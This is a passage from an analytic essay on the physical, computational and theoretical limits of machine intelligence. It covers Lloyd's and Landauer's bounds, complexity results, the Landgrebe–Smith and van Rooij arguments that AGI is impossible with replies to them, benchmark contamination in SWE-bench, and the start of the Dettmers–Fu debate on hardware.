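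The arguments don't provide a method either. Simulating a brain would require a detailed map of a human brain and much better knowledge of how neurons work. Another approach would be to repeat evolution inside a computer. Snyder-Beattie and Dewey report an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumed 10²⁵ neurons on Earth evolving for a billion years. Simulating that in one year would take about 10³⁹ operations per second, the speed of more than 10²¹ Fugaku supercomputers. Much of evolution didn't select for intelligence, so a search directed at intelligence could need much less computation, but nobody knows how much less.

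Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. His estimate for the brain covers only the computation needed for running, and he warns that it doesn't imply that equally capable machines will arrive soon.

The brain shows that a human-level mind can run on 20 watts. Ten of the graphics processors that Carlsmith used as an example would reach 10¹⁵ operations per second. They cost about $100,000 in 2020 and drew about 3,000 watts, 150 times as much as a brain, but no law of physics requires a human-level mind to use that much power.

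## What physics does limit: Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

The laws of physics limit how fast a given amount of matter can compute and how much information it can store. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated both limits for an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He derived them from a few constants of nature, such as the speed of light and Planck's constant, so they apply whatever technology the computer uses.

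### Energy sets the speed

To compute, a machine has to change from one state to another that is distinguishable from it, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for such a change:

t = πħ / 2E

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. The more energy a system has, the faster it can change. One joule allows at most 2/(πħ), or about 6 × 10³³, operations per second.

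A kilogram of matter contains mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, roughly the energy of a 20-megaton bomb. Lloyd's computer could therefore perform at most 2mc²/πħ, or about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't change this total. With a million processors, each has a millionth of the energy and runs at a millionth of the speed.

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. His limit is c²/h per kilogram, where h is Planck's constant. This is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Critics said that he had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle, a problem the Margolus–Levitin theorem avoids.

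The true limit may be lower. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (Gambini, Porto and Pullin, 2005) starts from the idea that no clock can be perfectly accurate, because a more accurate clock has to be more massive, and too much mass in a small space becomes a black hole. The paper calculates that the resulting errors would reduce Lloyd's limit to about 10⁴⁷ operations per second. This calculation is less secure than Lloyd's because it depends on unsettled ideas about quantum gravity.

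### Entropy sets the memory

A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits. Entropy measures the number of states on a logarithmic scale, so a kilogram of matter in a litre can store at most S / (k ln 2) bits, where S is its maximum entropy and k is Boltzmann's constant.

Lloyd estimated this entropy by imagining all the matter turned into light inside the litre. The light would have a temperature of about 590 million degrees and an entropy of 2.04 × 10⁸ joules per degree, which corresponds to 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Other kinds of particle would add a little, but it would take a 10,000-fold increase in the number of kinds to raise the estimate tenfold.

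The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, is a more general limit on information. A system of energy E and radius R can hold at most 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits, whatever it is made of. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, roughly 75 billion times Lloyd's estimate. A black hole reaches the bound exactly. A one-kilogram black hole would be far smaller than a proton, so it would store only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about five petabytes, and it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

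The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of the computer can communicate. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, and in that time each bit in Lloyd's computer could flip about ten billion times. The machine would therefore be much more useful for problems that divide into many nearly independent parts than for calculations in which each step needs the result of the last. A smaller machine has shorter delays but also less memory.

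### Why nobody can build it

In an ordinary computer, almost all the energy stays in the mass of the atoms, and a great many electrons represent each bit. To reach Lloyd's limits, engineers would have to turn all the matter into energy and still control every particle. Lloyd compares the memory of such a machine to a thermonuclear explosion.

Getting rid of errors would be just as hard. The computer's surface could radiate away about 7 × 10⁴⁰ faulty bits per second, so the machine could tolerate only about one error in ten billion operations. Even then, it would have to take in and give off energy at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

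Lloyd also considers a computer made of ordinary matter. A kilogram has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit that could flip 10¹⁵ times a second, the machine would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Experimental quantum computers already store information on single atoms, but nobody knows how to control 10²⁵ of them. Reading the memory one bit at a time would also be slow. At a trillion bits per second, even 10²³ bits would take more than 3,000 years.

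### The cost of erasing a bit

Computers also produce heat. In the 1950s John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this minimum applies only to operations that lose information.

Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to contain 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0. The number of possible states falls from two to one, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't decrease, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which means that they absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, this is

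1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures, and 20 watts, the brain's power, for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. A colder computer releases less heat per bit erased, but on Earth a refrigerator has to pump that heat into room-temperature surroundings, and even a perfect one would use all the energy saved.

Reversible computing avoids the limit by not losing information. If you know the output of a NOT operation, you can work out the input. This isn't true of AND, because an output of 0 could come from the inputs 00, 01 or 10. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation using only reversible steps. One such step is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which don't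 change. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. A computer can therefore work out an answer, copy it into blank memory, and run backwards to undo its intermediate results instead of erasing them.

In principle, a logical operation has no minimum heat output. But the heat approaches zero only if the computer runs extremely slowly, and correcting errors still requires erasing bits, which releases heat. Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that release considerably less heat than conventional ones.

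### Erasures, operations and floating-point operations

Lloyd's speed limit applies to elementary logical operations, such as flipping a bit, while Landauer's limit applies to erasures, which reversible operations avoid. AI developers usually count floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of numbers such as 3.14. Multiplying two ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers involves multiplying two 24-digit binary fractions. With the method taught in schools, that takes 576 AND operations and about 550 one-digit additions of about five operations each, or more than 3,000 logical operations.

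Confusing units can change an answer by many orders of magnitude. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, estimate that a language model uses about 1.8 joules to produce one token. They put the Landauer minimum for a token at 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the model uses about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum. But their minimum covers only 12 bits for the token itself, and they say that producing a token takes about 10¹² floating-point operations. If each operation erased 3,000 bits, the minimum would be about 9 × 10⁻⁶ joules, and the model would use about 200,000 times that. The larger ratio compares the model with an ideal machine that erases almost nothing along the way, and the smaller one compares it with a machine that does the same calculations using perfect components.

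The known limits on speed and heat leave plenty of room for ASI, even by a demanding definition. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and to take perhaps a tenth of the time. Suppose there are 50,000 experts, and that Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second is enough to match each brain. Running all of them at ten times human speed would take 5 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations per second, or about 1.5 × 10²⁴ logical operations per second. A kilogram of ordinary matter at Lloyd's limit could do several million billion times as much. If every operation erased one bit, the Landauer minimum would be about 4,300 watts, the power of two electric kettles. This calculation doesn't show how to build or program such a machine.

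### Bits learned per joule

A computer can perform a huge number of operations without learning anything. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) therefore proposes measuring how much a system learns about its environment per joule. The measure counts only new information about how the environment works that the system retains. If a robot doesn't know which of eight equally likely layouts a building has, learning and remembering the layout counts as three bits, no matter how much video the robot recorded to find out.

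For a system that keeps reusing a limited memory, the derived maximum is 1 / (kT ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 kelvins. This matches the Landauer figure because a system with a full memory must erase something before storing anything new.

The result depends on which energy one counts. Suppose a system receives a blank memory of a million bits from outside and uses reversible gates to copy a million unknown bits into it. If the gates work slowly enough, they release almost no heat, but someone had to use energy to blank the memory beforehand. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore say that the accounting boundary must include the preparation of fresh memory. Otherwise, a developer could report almost any efficiency by moving energy use outside the boundary.

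The paper also compares two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and one billion adjustable weights, trained on the same text. A compression program based on the smaller model would need 3.44 bits per token for a test text, and one based on the larger model would need 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model would save about 450 million bits. It took about 4.4 billion joules more to train, so that saving is about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

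The score depends on the number of tokens, and the choice of a billion was arbitrary. With a trillion tokens of the same kind, the same two models would score about 100 bits per joule, although neither had learned anything more. The score therefore doesn't show that AI learns with less than a billionth of a trillionth of the possible efficiency. The measure can be used to compare training methods under fixed conventions, and Takahashi and Hayashi recommend it mainly for that. They also point out that learning a lot about an environment doesn't guarantee success at any goal, so they propose a separate measure of how much control a system has per joule.

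### Forecasts of chaotic systems

A machine with unlimited computing power could still lack the information it needs. Sotala discussed the argument that small errors in a forecast grow with time. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially. Suppose the errors double every two days, and a forecast is useful until its error reaches some fixed size. If the instruments become a million times more accurate, the error needs about 20 extra doublings (log₂ 1,000,000) to reach that size, so the forecast lasts only about 40 days longer.

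Another millionfold improvement would add another 40 days. Adding a whole year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate. The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this idealised system, because errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large weather systems.

Greater intelligence can help choose what to measure, but it can't recover details that nobody measured. It may also reduce the need for long forecasts. A person balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will lean a minute from now, but can keep it upright with small corrections. A machine could steer some chaotic systems the same way if it can observe them often enough and push them hard enough.

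### Problems that grow faster than computers

Some problems include all the information needed to solve them but have an enormous number of possible solutions. In 3-SAT, for example, the task is to determine whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all.

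*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that needs only about 1.618ⁿ steps. The table shows roughly how many variables a computer could handle in a year with each method, if every assignment or step took one operation.

| Computer | Trying every assignment | 1985 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations per second | 74 variables | 107 variables |
| Lloyd's computer | 193 variables | 278 variables |

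Lloyd's computer is more than 10³⁵ times as fast, but with either method it can handle less than three times as many variables. A quantum computer could search the assignments in about the square root of the number of steps, which would at most double the figures in the first column. The table's figures are for the hardest cases, and people who solve 3-SAT problems for industry do much better because real problems often have patterns that a program can exploit.

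Computer scientists still don't know how hard the hardest cases of 3-SAT are. 3-SAT belongs to NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P = NP, every problem in the class has an algorithm whose running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists. Many also believed the exponential time hypothesis of 1999, that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed positive number c.

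In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic proved this hypothesis false. For any positive c, however small, some algorithm eventually does better. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a more elementary proof, for which they used ChatGPT extensively (Cook 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). The discovery has no practical use so far. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every assignment only above 10^10,000 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Lance Fortnow adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new method gives no improvement on some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

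Even so, the episode is a warning against treating an unproved limit as a law of nature. A proved limit, however, holds no matter how intelligent the solver is. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that any circuit that computes the permanent using only addition and multiplication must grow faster than every fixed power of the grid's width. The proved minimum is still far below the size of the best known circuits.

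Fortnow thinks P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he points out that either answer might make little practical difference. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while existing programs keep solving the problems people care about. Complexity limits apply to human brains too, so they don't stop machines from outperforming people on the same problems.

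### Experiments that run in real time

Some knowledge comes only from waiting. To learn whether a drug still protects patients after ten years, researchers need ten years of observations, unless an earlier sign turns out to predict the result. More machines can design and analyse more trials at once, but the observations still take ten years.

As with software releases, the slow steps limit the gain. If a project takes one year of thought and four years of experiments, a machine that thinks instantly saves only that one year. To save much more time, it would have to run fewer experiments or replace them with simulations. Genewein and colleagues think that simulation may not be precise enough for complex systems such as living organisms and economies. They add that building things takes time and energy, however good the design.

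This constraint varies a lot between subjects. Mathematicians hardly need experiments, which may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. Software tests often take seconds or minutes, while a study of childhood can take decades. Genewein and colleagues conclude that fundamental limits like these rarely show whether an ASI could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing.

### Does intelligence level off?

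The limits on forecasting and search do not support Arle's thesis that intelligence levels off. Huge increases in resources bring only small gains in both, but the gains never reach a maximum. In the chaotic system, every millionfold improvement in measurement adds another 40 days to the forecast.

Performance does level off in tasks that have a best possible result. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, and a superintelligence could do no better against either of them. Proving theorems has no such maximum, since there are always harder theorems, so the thesis is true of some tasks and probably false of others. Even where it is true, the maximum may be far above the human level. Chess also has a maximum, but the best programs are so much stronger than the world champion that human players were clearly nowhere near it.

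At the opposite extreme, some people expect AI to improve itself faster and faster. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) study when this would make capability infinite in a finite time. In the simplest case, capability I grows at a rate of a × I^p. Suppose I starts at 1 and a is 0.1 per year. If p is 1, capability doubles about every seven years but never becomes infinite. If p is 2, it becomes infinite after ten years. Jafari and colleagues argue that limits on power, memory and data transfer cap the rate of improvement and can rule out infinite capability in a finite time.

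The cap is unsurprising, since no physical quantity in a computer can become infinite, and it still allows a very large rise. Genewein and colleagues expect this kind of growth to follow an S-shaped curve that flattens when it meets an obstacle, but they say nobody knows where the flattening would begin.

### The ceiling in each definition

No agent can have a Legg–Hutter score above 1, because the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1, and so do the rewards within each environment. The highest possible score is AIXI's, and nobody knows how close people are to it. If a typical person scored 0.6 and AIXI 0.8, the best possible machine could score at most a third more than the person. It might still be vastly better at science, because complicated environments have so little weight in the score.

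The ten-domain profile stops at the human level, and DeepMind's scale ends when a machine outperforms everyone in the human sample. These ceilings come from the design of the scales, so they aren't evidence that intelligence itself has a limit.

Chollet's formula sets no maximum score, but learning can't be infinitely efficient. Except by a lucky guess, a system can't discover an unknown rule without evidence, so its prior knowledge and experience must together supply the whole solution. The fast learner in the earlier example was already at this limit, since it never needed to see anything twice. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a player can't finish a level in fewer moves than the shortest solution. If that solution takes five moves and people typically need ten, no machine can be more than twice as efficient as people on that level.

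OpenAI's charter sets a threshold for AGI but no scale above it. If a company's machines already did every job better than people, becoming ten times as productive wouldn't change whether they met the charter's definition. The top category in the levels of AGI has no limit on how far a system can exceed humans. The value of a machine's work has no built-in maximum either, although energy, materials and customers are finite.

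## Two arguments that machines cannot reach general intelligence

The physical limits on computing are so far above the human level that they give no reason to think machines can't match people. Anyone who thinks general intelligence is out of reach needs another argument. One is that nobody can model a mind well enough to build one. Another is that learning to behave like a person from examples would take an impossible amount of computation.

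### Physical minds without adequate models

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend their 2022 book's claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They are strict materialists, so they don't think the mind needs a soul or anything else outside physics. They object that science has no adequate mathematics for systems like the human body.

They distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems. A complex system has interdependent parts, keeps exchanging energy with its surroundings, and behaves differently in different contexts. The range of states it can be in also changes. A person living among other people is such a system. In a conversation, for example, each remark changes the context and may change what the speakers want.

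Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. If nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no computer, however fast, can reproduce its behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist, such as language models that mostly get syntax right. But they think reproducing intelligence requires a model of the whole system, and they point out that even partly disrupting the brain, for instance with a drug, impairs how it works.

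### A gamble with two averages

The formal part of the argument uses the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time in one history equals the average over all possible histories:

lim (1/T) ∫ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average over time along a single history X, as the time T grows without limit, and the right side is the average across histories. For example, the average roll is about 3.5 whether you roll one die a million times or a million dice once. A process is non-ergodic if the two averages differ, or if the average over time never converges.

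Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth across players grows by 5% a round, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the players' average final balance is about $13,000, but the typical player ends up with 52 cents. Only about one player in seven comes out ahead, and a few players who win enormous amounts account for the high average. An investor who looked only at that average would badly overestimate how much she was likely to end up with.

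### From changing data to failed learning

Machine learning adjusts a program to reduce its average error on a set of examples. That average predicts future errors well if the future examples come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic, so a machine in use will always meet situations that its training data did not represent. If so, a low training error does not guarantee that the machine will perform well in use.

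The machine may still succeed without a guarantee. Someone who learned to drive in Arizona has no guarantee of coping with a Norwegian winter, but many such drivers manage.

Non-ergodicity is also different from unfamiliar data. Wealth in Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a program that watched a few hundred rounds could learn the two multipliers and the odds, and calculate both averages. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then something other than non-ergodicity makes those systems hard to learn, and the formal definition no longer supports the conclusion.

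Learning theory doesn't always need a fixed distribution either. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have proved guarantees for programs that choose among competing rules. Suppose a program has 100 rules for predicting whether something will happen. In each round it picks one at random, favouring those with the best records. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected error rate can stay within about 1.5 percentage points of the best rule's, even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the outcomes. Later versions allow the best rule to change occasionally, but the guarantee weakens the more often it changes.

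These theorems answer only part of the objection. If all 100 rules perform poorly, so does the program, and nobody has a list of rules that would cover every situation a person might face. AIXI avoids this problem by considering every computable environment, ergodic or not, but no computer can run it.

People are the hardest case for Landgrebe and Smith to explain. They say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. But a brain is a physical system shaped by evolution and past experience, so an argument that no such system can cope with a changing world would rule out people too. If people can cope, some physical process makes it possible, and Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why no machine could use it.

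One of their answers is that much human skill is practical and unconscious, so no suitable training data could ever exist. But a child learns to ride a bicycle by practising, without a dataset, and a robot could practise too. People also cope less well than the argument assumes. The stockbrokers discussed earlier, for example, never develop real expertise at predicting markets.

### Simulation, evolution and trained networks

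Landgrebe and Smith have three objections to the premise that a computer can simulate a brain. The first is that the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is only a conjecture, which is true but doesn't settle whether the premise is correct.

Their next objection is that a simulation needs the brain's equations and its starting state. A brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, so nobody could measure all this. The objection is strong against copying a particular brain particle by particle. It is weaker against building a mind that works as well as a typical one, because the noise in neurons makes such detail unnecessary. It also concerns what people can find out, so it bears on whether a simulation is possible in practice. Landgrebe and Smith say that a simulation could be possible in principle even if nobody ever obtains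 the models needed to build it.

Finally, they argue that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain and not predict an open environment. But the original brain can't predict its environment perfectly either. A simulated engineer who handled surprises as well as the real one would have human-level intelligence.

Building intelligence also does not obviously require a model of a brain. Evolution produced brains without a model, by varying organisms and keeping those that reproduced. Similarly, AI developers write a learning procedure that produces the skills, often without understanding the resulting system. Even a hand-written program can outperform its programmers. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives the example of Deep Blue, which played better chess than any of its programmers because it did some of what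 they tried to do, such as considering possible continuations, much faster and more accurately.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess is a logic system. They also regard a trained network as an implicit model, and deny that training can ever produce an adequate model of a complex system. A large enough neural network can provably approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, but they rightly say that this doesn't show that training on finite data will find the right network.

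That is a reason to doubt current methods, but it doesn't prove that every search must fail. Evolution's search succeeded, though it took billions of years and tested its results in the real world. Whether engineers can find a search that needs far fewer resources is a practical question that the definition of ergodicity can't settle.

### What the benchmarks measured

Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case when they criticise benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems from public projects on GitHub. A model has to change the code so that it passes the project's own tests. SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, became a standard measure of progress, and the best systems scored about 80% on it.

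Landgrebe and Smith report that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this subset in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions without searching for them, a strong sign that the models had seen those solutions in training.

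Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look worse than it is, while memorised solutions make it look better. The 59.4% figure covers only problems that a model had trouble with, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark was probably lower.

A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes code that isn't public. Leading models scored roughly 23% when it was released, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the gap.

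They find similar problems in Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that a bad benchmark can't show that an ability is absent. They therefore predict that machines will fail if testers keep supplying new problems that developers can't train on, because machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". ARC-AGI-3's private games and TheoPhysEval's unpublished physics problems are tests of roughly this kind, and GPT-6 Astra did very well on both.

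### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

A more famous problem was solved six weeks after the paper appeared. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can be from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

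The proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement the Lean and Mathlib communities published the next day, certifies that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independent programs accept the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Readers can therefore know that the proof works without trusting Claude or even understanding the argument.

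Landgrebe and Smith may mean that machines can't solve problems that need new ideas. Their prediction is false if taken literally, since no training text could have contained this proof, but that reading is too easy to refute because almost any page a chatbot writes is a new sequence of tokens.

In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. One could therefore call it a recombination of known ideas. If so, recombination can produce results that no mathematician who knew the same ideas had found. The answer wasn't simply looked up, either. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem.

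Alpöge's part in the work is a better reason for caution. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered Claude away from a simpler version of the problem and towards one in which he thought a pair of ideas could be combined. He says that Claude itself made an essential suggestion for a late part of the proof. The proof is evidence of what an expert and a machine can do together over several months. OpenAI's October release of 377 mathematical results is more relevant to what machines can do with little help because, as Torres also notes, most of the results came from a single prompt.

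Landgrebe and Smith's best defence is that mathematics is a logic system with fixed rules, and Lean can check whether each step is valid. The proof is strong evidence against their prediction about novel problems, but only weak evidence against their thesis about complex systems.

Some recent results come from messier subjects. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But a computer can still check whether an attack works. A direct test of the thesis would have machines and people run similar businesses for a year, with customers and competitors who change their behaviour in response.

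Impossibility claims also deserve some caution because forecasts have been so inaccurate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

Of the four definitions of general intelligence, Chollet's is the closest to the one Landgrebe and Smith presuppose, because both concern new situations. Theirs is stricter, because it requires an adequate response with no preparation at all, while Chollet's allows experience but rates a system lower the more it needs. Their argument has less force against the definition in OpenAI's charter, because a machine could outperform people at most valuable work and still handle some open-ended situations badly.

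### Learning human behaviour from examples

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. They claim to prove that finding such a program by machine learning is intractable, meaning that as the situations it must handle become more complex, the work grows so fast that no realistic amount of time or data would be enough.

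They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The data have no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program *A*, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

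Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B_s* contains the ones a person might show in *s*. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*, where *n* is the length of the situation's description.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which ten are human-like. Random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², the program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia needs only a small but non-negligible chance of finding such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues make the task this easy so that its difficulty will be a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

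The proof compares her task with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver sees strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that either some small, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is intractable, on the usual assumption that the hardest problems in NP have no fast algorithm.

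Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the program it produced on fresh examples. After enough repetitions, finding a program that beat chance would show that the first case was true, and finding none would point to the second. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's theorem rules out. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it rigorously.

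### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the argument is flawed because *D* means two different things. In the description of the task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a fast program could generate examples. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, while Dr Ingenia needs a method that learns only one of them.

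Her method could fail on Hirahara's strings and still work on human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and writers rarely produce random letters. But the proof also covers data scrambled by a cryptographic function, which engineers design so that nobody can recover the input from the output.

Guerzhoy points out that one could replace human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even apply to telling whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

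Although 3-SAT is hard in the worst case, a computer can quickly solve any 3-SAT problem whose conditions all involve at most two variables. Human behaviour may likewise be easier to learn than the hardest cases. To prove their claim, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If the data include the written steps, learning becomes easier. Without those steps, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason, just as nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that the data don't include.

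A proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the kinds of pattern that a learning method favours. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to images. Some bias suits human behaviour too, since children learn it from a limited number of examples. Evolution adapted their brains to the task, so a good starting point exists, but Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that engineers can find one.

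His reply removes the support for van Rooij and colleagues' claim that current systems fail to capture human behaviour even approximately. The larger Pythia model in the earlier comparison needed 2.98 bits per token, so it typically gave the token a writer used a probability of about one in eight. A random guess from its vocabulary would be right about once in 50,000 tries. Even this fairly small model therefore beats chance at predicting text by far more than Dr Ingenia's task requires. However, text is only a small part of human behaviour, and results from one model don't show how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex.

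The definition behind the theorem is closest to the human cognitive profile, since both take people as the standard. But the theorem's definition requires a machine to do what people would do, including their mistakes, while the profile requires it to be able to do what people can do. So even a valid proof would not rule out a machine that is better than people. For example, everyone who tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026 failed, so until then a machine that proved it would have counted as less human-like than one that gave up.

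## Whether today's hardware rules out AGI soon: the exchange between Dettmers and Fu

Even if a machine is possible in principle, it may need more chips, memory and money than anyone can supply in the next few years. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let large models run on less hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argued that digital computers were close to their practical limits and that developers had one or two years of useful scaling left. Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego and the company Together AI, replied within a week that developers were wasting most of the hardware they already had.

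### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

Dettmers points out that a computer has to bring pieces of information together before it can process them. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but they help less with moving data, because in his account the resources needed for movement grow with the square of the distance. For example, a processor's caches, which are stores of fast memory, all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data sit farther from the arithmetic units. Memory already takes up almost all the area of a modern chip. Dettmers says engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

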